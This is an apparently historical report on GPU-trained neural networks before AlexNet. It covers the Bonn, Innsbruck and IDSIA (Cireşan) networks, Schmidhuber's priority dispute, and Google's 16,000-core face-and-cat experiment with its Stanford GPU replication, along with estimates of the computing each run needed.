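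In *Evaluation of Pooling Operations in Convolutional Architectures for Object Recognition*, Scherer, Müller and Behnke (2010) compared two ways of shrinking the output of a convolutional layer. One averages each small neighbourhood, and the other, max pooling, keeps only its largest value. Max pooling, which AlexNet later used, cut the error on NORB from 7.3% to 5.2%. The researchers' convolution code came from Alex Krizhevsky, so he was already sharing fast GPU routines with other laboratories two years before AlexNet.

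In 2010, Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig of the University of Innsbruck described a general CUDA library for convolutional networks in *Performance and Scalability of GPU-based Convolutional Neural Networks*. The library used Microsoft's unrolling method and ran on a PC that cost about €900. They tested only its speed, on handwritten digits, but theirs was the only one of these groups to compare the GPU with a carefully optimised CPU program.

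| Work | Image size in speed tests | Speedup | CPU program used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uetz and Behnke | Up to 256 × 256 | 8–82× | One core, no manual optimisation |
| Scherer and Behnke | Up to 512 × 512 | 95–115× | One core, optimised by the compiler |
| Scherer and colleagues | Not given | About 100× | Own CPU program |
| Strigl and colleagues | 29 × 29 to 104 × 104 | 3–24× | Simple program |
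| Strigl and colleagues | 29 × 29 to 104 × 104 | 2–8× | Program using Intel's optimised libraries |

The Bonn figures overstate the GPU's advantage because they compare it with only one of the CPU's four cores. The Innsbruck figures probably understate it. Strigl and colleagues trained on one image at a time, which leaves much of a GPU idle, and their speedup over the optimised program rose from 2.2 to 8.3 as the images grew from 32 to 104 pixels across. For networks of AlexNet's size, these cards were probably around ten or twenty times faster than a CPU, which is consistent with the Stanford times.

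### Why none of these networks became AlexNet

Lack of computing power does not fully explain the delay, at least in Bonn. Scherer and Behnke's paper from December 2009 includes a photograph of two desktop machines with eight GPUs each, on which they planned to train larger networks with natural images. If those GPUs matched the GTX 285, one machine had more than twice the combined peak speed of the two cards that trained AlexNet. Memory was a tighter limit, since with 1 gigabyte per card they could process only a few dozen large images at once, and they merged two kinds of layer to save space. They also had not yet made several GPUs work on one network.

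These researchers would have run out of training images before they ran out of computing power. Scherer and colleagues tried their network on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories plus a background category, and trained it on the usual 30 images per category, or about 3,000 in all. The network got about 1% of the training images wrong and 52% of the test images. It had practically memorised its examples, and a faster computer would only have let it do so sooner. Uetz and Behnke's *Locally-connected Hierarchical Neural Networks for GPU-accelerated Object Recognition* (2009) also reports overfitting unless the training images were shifted at random. With shifting, the error on the LabelMe images stopped improving noticeably after about 100 passes, which took only two hours.

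LabelMe had over 175,000 photographs, many showing several objects, but Uetz and Behnke used only 50,000 images for training and testing combined because these already filled 10 gigabytes of memory uncompressed. They planned to keep the images compressed and unpack them during training, which required programming but no new hardware. ImageNet appeared that same year, and its contest began in 2010.

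Even with ImageNet's million labelled images, a Bonn network might not have matched AlexNet, because some of the know-how for training it was missing. Better remedies for overfitting, such as dropout, could have closed some of the gap between training and test errors, but these groups didn't have them. Scherer and Behnke also couldn't find suitable correction sizes for each layer by trial, so they used an algorithm that adapts them for every weight.

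These results also gave other researchers little reason to change their methods. The Stanford and Innsbruck groups reported computing speeds, and the Bonn group's best results were on images of toys and digits. In Switzerland, Dan Cireşan and his colleagues would soon take supervised GPU networks much further on similar small images.

### Why pre-training looked like the way forward

Many researchers who had the hardware for large networks in these years expected to use it for unsupervised pre-training, which was reasonable given what they knew. Scherer and Behnke cite earlier findings that networks with more than three hidden layers often learn slowly and settle on a poor solution when started from random weights. They give shrinking gradients in the lower layers as one reason. Pre-training offered a way around this because each layer learns from the one directly below, so no error signal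 has to travel through the whole network.

The shortage of labels also favoured unsupervised learning. Each label carries 10 bits or less, so a few thousand labelled photographs can't determine millions of weights. Learning to predict the image itself provides much more information. Even a 30-by-30-pixel black-and-white character contains up to 900 bits, though the true figure is lower because neighbouring pixels are so alike. Raina and colleagues wanted to train on tens of millions of unlabelled examples, which cost almost nothing to collect. They also cited research on language, where simple models had overtaken complex ones because people could train them on far more data. Pre-trained networks soon did well in speech recognition too.

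Even Uetz and Behnke, who got good results by training only on labelled images from random starting weights, planned to add pre-training next. Yet the Bonn group's results gave some reason to doubt that pre-training was necessary, and later work confirmed that it was unnecessary with large labelled collections. On NORB, Scherer and colleagues reached an error rate of 4.6% without pre-training, while Nair and Hinton had reported 5.2% for a deep belief network that also learned from extra unlabelled images. Uetz and Behnke's error rate was lower still, at 2.9%. But NORB has almost 5,000 labelled training examples for each of its five categories, so these results could not show how to train a large network when labels were scarce.

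## Cireşan's GPU networks, 2010–2012

Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier and their colleagues at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano directed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, came closer to AlexNet than any earlier group. Between 2010 and 2012 they trained deep networks on labelled images without pre-training, and won four image contests before AlexNet won ILSVRC. By January 2011 they were using a computer with two GTX 580 graphics cards, the same type later used to train AlexNet, and two older GTX 480s.

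### Plain networks and deformed digits

Cireşan began in 2008. He told NVIDIA in an interview that CUBLAS could handle simple fully connected networks but not convolutional ones, and that no other library existed, so he wrote all his code directly in CUDA.

Cireşan's first results came from simple, fully connected networks. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether back-propagation alone failed to train deep networks, as most researchers believed, or just needed more time. They trained five networks on the MNIST digits using one GTX 280, the same model of card that the Stanford group had used for its deep belief networks. The CPU times in the table are estimates, calculated by multiplying the GPU times by 40, the speedup they measured for the forward and backward passes.

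| Neurons in hidden layers | Weights | Time on the GPU | Estimated time on the CPU | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.34 million | 23.4 hours | 39 days | 0.49% |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 million | 44.2 hours | 74 days | 0.46% |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 million | 66.7 hours | 111 days | 0.41% |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 million | 114.5 hours | 191 days | 0.35% |
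| Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 million | 107.7 hours | 180 days | 0.44% |

The activation function was a stretched version of tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1:

y = 1.7159 tanh(0.6666a)

The activation function's slope at zero is about 1.14, compared with 1/4 for the sigmoid, so the error signal need not shrink much as long as most neurons stay near the middle of the curve. This may help explain why even the network with nine hidden layers learned. LeCun and colleagues had already published the same function in 1998.

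A network with twelve million weights would easily memorise 60,000 digits, so the program deformed every training image differently before each pass, and the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The program rotated or slanted the digits by up to 15 degrees (half that for 1s and 7s, which look alike), stretched them, and bent them to imitate the tremor of a writing hand. It bent a digit by giving each pixel a random displacement, then smoothing the displacements so that neighbouring pixels moved together. Deforming the whole set took 93 seconds on the CPU, so Cireşan moved the smoothing to the graphics card too, which made the routine ten times as fast.

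The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The previous record was 39, held by a convolutional network with pre-training. A difference of four digits is too small to establish that the plain network was better, but matching the record showed that pre-training and special architectures were unnecessary here. The improvement over earlier plain networks is much clearer, since the best of them had misread 70.

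Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than advances in algorithms and software. They wrote that computing power per euro had been growing 100- to 1,000-fold per decade, while their training algorithm was decades old. This is convincing for the record itself, because few people would have waited six months for a CPU to finish. But it took far less computing to refute the common belief that deep networks couldn't learn from random weights. All the networks got below 1% error in under two hours on the GPU, or a little over three days on the CPU, so researchers could have refuted it several years earlier if they had been willing to try. An error just under 1% would not have impressed anyone, though, since a network with a single hidden layer had done better in 2003.

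The result also depended on labelled data that was easy to generate. Distorting an image of a handwritten 4 produces another plausible 4 with a known label. This works less well for photographs of dogs, because distorting a picture of a poodle cannot produce a picture of a terrier.

### Dividing a convolutional network among threads

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues next turned to convolutional networks. In January 2011, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* described a GPU program for convolutional networks of any size and depth. Earlier GPU versions had fixed particular layer sizes in the code to suit the hardware.

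The program divides the work differently for each of the three steps of training. In the forward pass, each block of threads computes one map, meaning the output image of one filter, and each thread computes one neuron in it. A thread adds up the weighted sums from all the input maps that feed into its neuron, applies tanh and stores the result. The threads in a block use the same weights, so they can share them. A block can have at most 1,024 threads, so if a map has more neurons than that, the program gives each row its own block.

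The backward pass is harder because each output neuron must pass an error signal back to every input neuron under its filter, and the filters overlap. Cireşan's program assigns a thread to each input neuron, and the thread collects the contributions from all the outputs that used that neuron, so no two threads ever write to the same place. If the program took the more obvious approach of going through the output neurons and adding each one's contribution to the inputs, many threads would try to add to the same number at once and would have to wait for one another.

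Each thread must therefore compute which outputs to read. A filter that is K pixels wide and moves s pixels at a time covers columns sx to sx + K − 1 at position x, counting from zero. It covers column i at every position from (i − K + 1)/s, rounded up, to i/s, rounded down, as long as those positions exist. In the paper's illustration, a 5-by-5 filter moves two pixels at a time over a map of 29 by 29 neurons, which gives an output of 13 by 13. The filter covers column 10 at positions 3, 4 and 5, and the same holds for rows, so the neuron at (10, 10) receives nine error signals. It covers column 11 only at positions 4 and 5, so the neuron at (11, 11) receives four.

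For the third step, correcting the weights, each thread handles one weight of one filter.

Newer cards made this easier to program. The GTX 480 and 580 had a cache, a fast memory that automatically keeps recently used data close to the processors. Cireşan and colleagues found that switching from a GTX 285, the card used in Bonn, to a GTX 480 made their program two to three times as fast. The switch also spared them much of the hand-optimisation that Uetz and Behnke had complained about, so better hardware partly made up for missing know-how.

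### What more filters and more images were worth

The networks alternated convolutional layers with max pooling, which the Bonn group had recently found to work better than averaging. On MNIST, the best one reached 0.35% error again. It had seven hidden layers and learned faster than a network with four. After three passes through the data, its error was 0.97%, compared with 1.58% for the shallower network.

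Cireşan's networks had an average error of 2.53% on the NORB images of toys, compared with 2.87% for Uetz and Behnke. That gap is small compared with the variation from random starting weights, which alone moved the error of otherwise identical networks between 1.72% and 3.69%. The networks also relied on a fixed filter that emphasised contrast, and without it the error was 4.71%.

The number of experiments is more impressive than the record. One pass through NORB took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on a CPU. The group trained 250 networks on NORB to compare four set-ups. At five passes each, that would take about 25 days on one GPU, six days on four, or around four years on a single CPU. The speedup is relative to the group's own CPU program, so it probably overstates the GPU's advantage.

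The third test was CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky had introduced in his master's thesis. It has 50,000 training photographs, each only 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories such as birds and planes. It was the closest of the three to ImageNet, and Cireşan's results on it are direct evidence about whether compute or data was limiting networks.

| Filters per layer | Random shifts of the training images | Time per pass | Test error |
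|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 93 seconds | 28.87% |
| 100 | Up to 5% | 111 seconds | 20.26% |
| 200 | Up to 5% | 248 seconds | 19.90% |
| 300 | Up to 5% | 532 seconds | 19.51% |
| 400 | Up to 5% | 875 seconds | 19.54% |

Shifting the images by a pixel or two cut the error by almost nine percentage points and required almost no extra computation. Tripling the number of filters made training take almost five times as long but cut the error by less than one point, and adding still more filters brought no improvement. With 50,000 small images, more computing power could do little to reduce the error further. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that their networks seemed to be the best available image recognisers, provided there were enough labelled images.

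*Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, which Cireşan, Meier and colleagues presented at an AI conference later in 2011, reports the same error rates.

### Committees of networks and four contest wins

A year later, in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) trained several networks on differently prepared versions of the same images and averaged their predictions. For MNIST, they squeezed or stretched the digits to six widths, kept the originals as a seventh version, and trained five networks on each. The 35 networks had an average error of 0.44%, but their combined error was only 0.23%, close to the estimated human rate of 0.2%. Each network took almost 14 hours to train, so all 35 needed about 20 days on one card.

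On CIFAR-10, a committee of eight networks cut the error to 11.21%, from a previous best of 18.50%. Each convolutional layer had 300 filters, and the group now rotated and rescaled the images as well as shifting them.

Most of the group's public recognition came from contests. Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011*, a history of the system he now calls DanNet after Cireşan, lists four wins in a row:

| Date | Contest | Task |
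|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | ICDAR | Reading handwritten Chinese characters |
| August 2011 | IJCNN | Recognising German traffic signs |
| March 2012 | ISBI | Dividing images into regions |
| September 2012 | ICPR | Finding dividing cells in breast cancer tissue |

Some of the dates in his lists differ by a month or two, but the order is the same. For example, Schmidhuber (2012), an announcement posted in March of that year, dates the Chinese contest to June. It also lists an online round of the traffic sign contest in January 2011, in which the group took first and second place. *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images* gives the same months as the table for the last two wins.

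The margin was clearest on traffic signs. The committee misclassified 0.56% of the test images, compared with an average of 1.16% for human volunteers and 1.69% for the best competing program, another convolutional network, from LeCun's team. According to Schmidhuber, the best method without a neural network made six times as many errors as his group's. So a year before AlexNet, neural networks had beaten other methods in a public vision contest by a wider relative margin than AlexNet's. The task was much narrower, however, with 26,640 training images and 12,569 test images, each a cropped picture of one of 43 signs designed to be easy to tell apart. By early 2012, a committee of 25 networks had lowered the error to 0.54% after 37 hours of training on four GPUs.

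The Chinese data were far larger, with 3,755 different characters and 240 training examples of each. In later tests on such data, Cireşan and colleagues got an error rate of 6.5% on scanned characters, compared with 10.01% for the best earlier method. On characters recorded as pen strokes, their error rate was 5.61%, compared with 7.61% for the best earlier method. A pass through the training set took 3.4 hours on the GPU, and the group estimated that training on a CPU would have taken more than a year.

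### Item by item against AlexNet

The table compares three of these networks with AlexNet. The weights of the traffic sign and Chinese networks follow from their published layer sizes.

| | Largest plain digit network | Traffic sign network | Chinese character network | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 28 × 28, grey | 48 × 48, colour | 48 × 48, grey | 224 × 224, colour |
| Categories | 10 | 43 | 3,755 | 1,000 |
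| Labelled training images | 60,000 | 26,640 | 938,679 | 1.2 million |
| Weights | 12.1 million | 1.5 million | 3.5 million | 60 million |
| Layers with weights | 6 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Activation function | Scaled tanh | Scaled tanh | Scaled tanh | ReLU |
| Guards against overfitting | Deformed images | Shifted, rotated and rescaled images | Deformed images | Cutouts, mirror images and colour changes, dropout, pulling weights towards zero |
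| Images per weight correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 128 |

The three convolutional networks all use convolution and max pooling followed by fully connected layers, trained by back-propagation on labelled images. AlexNet differs in its activation function, its use of dropout and, above all, its scale. Its input has 65 times as many values as the Chinese-character network's, and it has 17 times as many weights.

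Surprisingly, the Chinese network had more categories than AlexNet and almost as many labelled images, so a large labelled collection did exist outside ImageNet. But handwritten characters are centred, flat and drawn in one colour on a plain background, so a network can learn to recognise them without learning anything about lighting, viewpoint, clutter or the many shapes that a category like "dog" includes. The data also took up much less space, at about 3 gigabytes compared with 27 for AlexNet's images.

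### The dispute over who came first

Schmidhuber has argued for more than a decade that his group's work was the real turning point. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), he wrote that groups at Toronto, Stanford and Google had adopted his team's GPU networks. He later objected to a 2015 review of deep learning in *Nature* that gave AlexNet the credit. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he calls AlexNet very similar to the 2011 system that won the traffic sign contest.

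His 2021 history gives the fullest version of the argument. By his account, the 2010 digit paper showed that deep networks did not need pre-training, and the 2011 networks showed that fast convolutional networks could beat the best existing methods. AlexNet then added ReLU and dropout, which helped but were not required to win vision contests. He writes that the one important task at the time was to use GPUs to speed up known techniques.

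The dates and some outsiders support him. Raschka, in *Machine Learning FAQ*, points out that Cireşan's convolutional networks came a year before AlexNet. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), a study of how much computing AI systems have used, cites these networks as evidence that the move to deep learning began sometime between 2009 and 2012, before AlexNet's win.

The claim that Toronto adopted the Lugano networks is weaker, at least for the code. Krizhevsky's convolution routines were in use in Bonn in 2010, before Cireşan's convolutional paper appeared. Hsu (2025), a curator at the Computer History Museum, reports in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that Krizhevsky built AlexNet by extending a program he had already written for CIFAR-10. The Toronto group knew of the Lugano work and cited it, but the two programs seem to have developed in parallel. This matters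 for the date because, if two groups were approaching the same result independently, the breakthrough did not depend on one unusually gifted programmer.

Small networks achieved the four wins without ReLU or dropout, but a network with 60 million weights might still have needed them on ImageNet.

*Munich 1991* (Ha and Schmidhuber, June 2026) traces nearly all the main building blocks of today's language models to 1991 papers from Schmidhuber's Munich group, including early forms of pre-training and of the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Schmidhuber adds that computing was millions of times more expensive then. *Five Months in Munich*, a commentary by akmaier from the same month, matches the 1991 papers with later systems such as the Transformer of 2017 and the very deep image network ResNet of 2015. Whether or not every match holds, gaps of 24 to 26 years between an idea and its success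 suggest that know-how of this general kind did not determine when the AlexNet breakthrough happened.

The usual reply to the claim about 2011 is that DanNet had less influence than AlexNet. Hsu writes that DanNet's wins were on smaller datasets and did not move the field of computer vision, whereas ImageNet was much larger and more comprehensive. Textbooks reflect the same judgement. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), for example, goes straight from LeCun's LeNet-5 of 1998 to AlexNet, whose win it treats as the turning point.

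The reply holds up well, except that "smaller" doesn't quite describe the Chinese characters. CIFAR-10 is a good test of it. The multi-column networks cut the best known error there by 39%. Seven months later, AlexNet, the same kind of network, achieved almost the same relative improvement, with an error 42% lower than the ILSVRC runner-up's. But CIFAR-10 had pictures 32 pixels wide in ten categories, while ILSVRC had full-sized photographs in 1,000 categories, and most vision researchers changed course only after the ILSVRC result.

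CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, accepted the multi-column paper in 2012, but wider attention came late. The Kurzweil Library's *How bio-inspired deep learning keeps winning competitions* (2012), an interview with Schmidhuber, refers to a New York Times report on one of the 2011 wins. The report appeared in November 2012, after AlexNet's victory.

### Why the group did not enter ILSVRC

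Schmidhuber says that DanNet won every contest it entered from 2011 to 2012. Other teams won ILSVRC in 2010 and 2011, so his group can't have entered DanNet in it. Neither the group's papers from those years nor his 2021 history gives a reason for not entering, so any explanation is a guess.

Cireşan's group was less prepared for the 2010 ImageNet contest than for the 2011 one. The GPU networks he published in 2010 were fully connected and classified small images of digits, and his convolutional program appeared only in January 2011. By the 2011 contest, the group had this program, max pooling, four suitable GPUs and good evidence that pre-training was unnecessary, and ImageNet's labelled photographs were available.

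Funding may have steered the group toward character recognition. Both the 2010 paper and the January 2011 paper acknowledge a Swiss innovation grant for a project called "Intelligent Fill in Form", and a system for processing forms needs to read characters. But the group also worked on images of toys, traffic signs and cells, so the grant can't have limited it strictly.

The speed of its program is a more interesting possibility. The Chinese-character network needs about 75 million multiplications for a forward pass, or roughly 450 million operations to train on one image. Training on 938,679 images took 3.4 hours, so the card performed about 35 billion operations per second, only 2% of a GTX 580's peak. AlexNet's training run averaged around 680 billion per card, about 20 times as many. One likely reason is that Cireşan's program, like Microsoft's in 2005, updated the weights after every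 image instead of in batches.

At the speed of the Chinese network, one AlexNet run would have taken about seven months on one card. Larger networks used the card more efficiently, and the best speedup that Cireşan and colleagues reported suggests closer to three months. The cards in Lugano were good enough, but the code was probably not yet fast enough for ImageNet at full size. The group could have rewritten it or used smaller images. With the existing code, four cards would have completed between seven and seventeen runs in a year. According to Hsu, Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting his network's settings and retraining it, and each run took less than a week.

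## Google's 16,000-core experiment

In the year before AlexNet's win, a group at Google and Stanford used 1,000 machines to train a network with about 17 times as many weights as AlexNet. This comes close to a natural experiment on the role of computing power. The group had far more processors than Krizhevsky and could use the same ImageNet labels, but chose a different kind of network. Their network did much worse than AlexNet at recognising ImageNet's photographs, though it should have done at least as well if computing power had been the only thing missing.

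Neuroscientists had found neurons that respond mainly to faces, or even to one particular person. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) mainly wanted to find out whether a network could develop such neurons from unlabeled images, rather than to win a recognition contest. Earlier unsupervised networks had mostly learned to detect simple features like edges. Le and colleagues suspected this was partly because training was slow, which led researchers to shrink their networks and images. According to Google's announcement of the project, most networks until then had only 1 to 10 million connections.

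### A separate filter for every position

The Google network was an autoencoder, which turns an image into a set of neuron responses and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Training needs no labels because the rebuilt image is compared with the original. The network had three stages of three layers each. In each stage, the first layer applied filters, which covered 18 by 18 pixels in the first stage. The second layer pooled the responses in each 5-by-5 neighbourhood by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The third evened out differences in brightness and contrast between parts of the image. Only the three filter layers had learned weights, compared with eight layers in AlexNet.

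For each image x, training tries to reduce

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + 0.1 × Σ_j √(ε + H_j(W₁ᵀx)²)

W₁ holds the filters and W₂ the weights that rebuild the image, so the first term measures how far the rebuilt image is from the original. H_j selects the filter responses that belong to pool j, and ε is a tiny constant. The second term adds up the outputs of all the pools. It keeps most of them close to zero, which is why such an autoencoder is called sparse.

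The second term also influences which filters share a pool. Suppose two filters respond to an image with strengths 3 and 4. In separate pools they add 3 + 4 = 7 to the total, but in the same pool they add only √(9 + 16) = 5. Training therefore favours pools of filters that tend to respond to the same images. Such a pool keeps responding when a pattern changes slightly, because another of its filters responds instead.

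Like Uetz and Behnke's network, Google's was not convolutional. Each place in the image had its own filters, which is why the network had a billion weights. Le and colleagues chose this design because it is closer to biology and lets a network learn to ignore other changes besides shifts in position. But it makes learning slower. Each filter in AlexNet's first layer learns from 3,025 overlapping patches of every photograph, while a filter in Google's first layer learns from only one. Google's network therefore has to learn the same kinds of edges again in every part of the picture.

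### Finding the face and cat neurons

The training images were 10 million colour frames of 200 by 200 pixels, each from a different YouTube video. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

Le and colleagues then looked for a face neuron with a test set of 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each neuron they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest output, counted an image as a face if the neuron's output was above the threshold, and kept the best accuracy. They repeated this for cats and human bodies with other test sets. The table gives the accuracy of the best neuron or filter from each method.

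| Method | Faces | Cats | Human bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Google's network before training | 67.0% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as filters | 74.0% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| Standard autoencoder, three layers | 72.3% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Standard autoencoder, six layers | 70.9% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
| K-means (sorting images into clusters) | 72.5% | 68.5% | 69.3% |
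| Google's network after training | 81.7% | 74.8% | 76.7% |

Choosing the best of many neurons by their accuracy on the test images inflates the result, but not by much, since the same procedure gave only 67.0% for faces in the untrained network. The face neuron also depended on faces in the training images. When Le and colleagues removed every training image in which a standard program detected a face, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%.

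The middle rows are more informative about computing power. Le and colleagues also ran the standard autoencoders and K-means on 1,000 machines for three days, and for faces these methods did no better than a filter copied from a training image. Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a blog post written by a Google employee the week the paper was presented at a conference in 2012, credits the advance to "just" applying more computation. The group's comparisons contradict this, because other methods achieved little with the same number of machines.

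### Spreading one network over 1,000 machines

Google used ordinary processors partly because GPUs had too little memory. In *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012) explain that GPUs gave little speedup when a network did not fit in the card's memory, which was typically less than 6 gigabytes. A billion weights take up 4 gigabytes, and training has to store other data too. Their software, DistBelief, divided the work in two ways.

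The first is model parallelism, in which each machine holds one part of the network. Google's face network ran on 169 machines, with the weights for the left side of the image on some machines and those for the right side on others. Each neuron took input only from a small area, so most of its inputs were on the same machine. The machines exchanged only the responses near the borders.

The second is data parallelism. Five copies of the network, running on 845 machines in total, each trained on a fifth of the images. They shared one master set of weights, stored on separate machines called parameter servers. Each copy fetched the current weights, processed a batch of 100 images, and sent back its corrections, which the servers applied immediately.

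The copies did not wait for one another, so their corrections were often slightly out of date. Suppose copy A fetches a weight of 0.50. While A is working, copy B sends a correction that lowers the weight to 0.48. The server then applies A's correction, which A calculated for 0.50, to 0.48. Dean and colleagues admit that there was little theory to show this was safe, but it worked very well in practice. Because the copies did not wait, a slow or broken machine also delayed only one of them.

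Communication between machines used up much of the cluster's computing power. The largest image network that Dean and colleagues tested, with 1.7 billion weights, ran just over 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one, so each machine contributed about 15% of what it could do alone. Much of the loss came from machines waiting for the slowest one to finish. A speech network with 42 million weights, closer to AlexNet's size, ran only 2.2 times as fast on eight machines as on one. Adding more machines slowed it down, because its layers were fully connected and every machine needed results from all the others. Training many copies of the network at once helped more. With enough copies, the cluster trained the speech network to a given accuracy in less than a tenth of the time a GPU needed, but this took thousands of cores.

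AlexNet mostly avoided these communication delays because its two cards sat in the same computer and could read each other's memory. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) calculate in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* that sending 1 gigabyte of weights over ordinary Ethernet takes at least 8 seconds. At that rate, sending AlexNet's 240 megabytes of weights would take about 2 seconds, while its cards needed less than 0.6 seconds to process a batch and update the weights. If the cards had been in separate computers and exchanged all their weights after every batch, they would have spent most of their time on the transfer.

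### The same experiment on three GPU servers

Coates and colleagues, including Andrew Ng from the Google project, rebuilt the experiment at Stanford with graphics cards. They used 16 servers, each with two four-core CPUs and four Nvidia GTX 680 gaming cards. An Infiniband network connected the servers at up to 56 gigabits per second.

Their first GPU code reached only 300 billion operations per second on cards capable of more than a trillion. It was slow because each neuron had its own weights and its own small window of inputs, which doesn't fit the standard routines for multiplying matrices. They changed the network so that blocks of neurons shared the same window of inputs, though each neuron kept its own weights. The program could then compute a block's responses to a batch of images as one matrix product, much as Microsoft's unrolling had done for convolution. This raised the speed to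 between 700 and 885 billion operations per second.

Three of the servers, with 12 graphics cards in total, could train a network of over a billion weights in a couple of days. Coates and colleagues' version had 1.8 billion weights and learned from 10 million YouTube thumbnails. On tests similar to Google's, its best neurons reached 88.2% accuracy for faces, 80.2% for upper bodies and 73.0% for cats.

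The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) repeats Wired's estimates of about $1 million for Google's equipment and $20,000 for the Stanford system. The $20,000 can hardly cover all 16 servers, since spending all of it on the 64 cards would allow only about $310 per card and leave nothing for the computers or the network. That figure fits the three-server version better. Even so, within about a year of Google's experiment, a university laboratory could afford to repeat it.

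The full cluster trained a network with 11.2 billion weights, more than six times as many as the smaller network, in about three days. Its best neurons did worse than the smaller network's on all three tests, scoring 86.5%, 74.5% and 69.4%. Coates and colleagues called this surprising and wrote that networks of this size might need new algorithms. They had not tuned the larger network much, so the result doesn't prove that size was useless, but it does show that they had more computing power than they knew how to use well.

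### How much arithmetic the runs needed

Google's run may have needed about as much useful arithmetic as AlexNet's, despite using 16,000 cores. Training on one image takes roughly six operations per weight if each weight is used once, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Google's network had a billion weights, which gives 6 billion operations per image, about the same as for AlexNet. One pass through the 10 million frames took about 6 × 10^16 operations, so Google would have needed about 11 passes to match AlexNet's 6.5 × 10^17.

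Le and colleagues don't give the number of passes. Coates and colleagues made two for the upper stages of their largest network, which suggests a low estimate. High estimates come from the hardware, assuming each core could do 50 billion operations per second, a quarter of the figure given earlier for a four-core CPU.

| Run | Assumption | Operations | Compared with one AlexNet run |
|---|---|---|---|
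| AlexNet, one network | 90 passes through 1.2 million images | 6.5 × 10^17 | 1 |
| Google, low | Two passes through 10 million images | 1.2 × 10^17 | 0.2 |
| Google, high | Five copies, each doing the work of 12 machines at peak speed | 1.2 × 10^19 | 19 |
| Google, upper limit | All 16,000 cores at peak speed for three days | 2.1 × 10^20 | 320 |
| Stanford, upper limit | 12 cards at a trillion operations per second for two days | 2.1 × 10^18 | 3 |

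The upper limit for Google is certainly far too high, because some cores only read data or sent messages, and communication slowed the rest. The Stanford figure is the most useful check, because a very similar network there learned equally good neurons, on the whole, with at most three times AlexNet's arithmetic. Google therefore used far more processors than AlexNet did, but may have done only slightly more useful arithmetic, or no more at all.

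By 2007, an organisation with a large cluster could already perform as many operations to train one model as AlexNet needed five years later. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used to train AI systems, lists two language models from June 2007 that took 7.7 × 10^17 and 1.4 × 10^18 operations on 400 and 1,500 processors. These models counted word sequences, which is much easier to divide among machines than training a neural network. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) estimates that neural networks needed a million times the computing power available in 1990, when he tried as a student to speed them up with 64 processors. By his account, that became available from about 2008.

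### ImageNet with 10,000 and 22,000 categories

Le and colleagues also tested their approach on ImageNet. They started with a network trained on unlabelled YouTube and ImageNet images, added a yes-or-no classifier for each category, and then trained the whole network on labelled images. On the 2011 release, which had 14 million images in about 22,000 categories, the network's top prediction was correct for 15.8% of the images. The best earlier system they knew of had reached 9.3%.

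This 15.8% is an accuracy, whereas AlexNet's 15.3% is an error rate. The equivalent error rate for Google's network, 84.2%, still isn't comparable with AlexNet's, because the network had only one guess among 22,000 categories. AlexNet had five guesses among 1,000, so random guessing would have been right once in 200 times. Google's network also had fewer training examples, about 320 per category compared with AlexNet's 1,200, because half of the images were reserved for testing.

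The 2009 release of ImageNet allows a fairer comparison. It has about 9 million images in roughly 10,000 categories, and both groups used half of the images for training and half for testing. Krizhevsky and colleagues used it to test a version of AlexNet with one extra convolutional layer. The figures below count only a model's first guess for each image.

| System | About 10,000 categories | About 22,000 categories |
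|---|---|---|
| Best earlier results cited by Le and colleagues | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Google, labelled images only | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Google, with pre-training | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| AlexNet with an extra layer | 32.6% | not tested |

On this harder task, AlexNet's design was right 1.7 times as often as Google's best network. It was still much less accurate than on the contest images, where a single AlexNet's first guess was right 59.3% of the time, so comparing results across different sets of categories would be misleading.

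Pre-training can't explain the gap between Google's network and AlexNet, because it added two to three points to Google's accuracy. The second row shows Google's result without pre-training, when the network started from random weights and learned only from labelled images by back-propagation, as AlexNet did. It was right half as often as AlexNet and slightly less often than the best earlier system.

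The two systems also differed in other ways, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those differences. AlexNet shared its filters across the image, had more learned layers, and used ReLU, dropout and altered copies of the training images. According to Dean and colleagues, the ImageNet pictures in Google's system were only 100 by 100 pixels, a fifth as many pixels as AlexNet's input. Effort may have mattered too. Krizhevsky spent a year tuning for labelled photographs, whereas Le and colleagues were mainly interested in learning without labels and chose their settings to keep training fast. A team with the same cluster and a different goal might have done much better.

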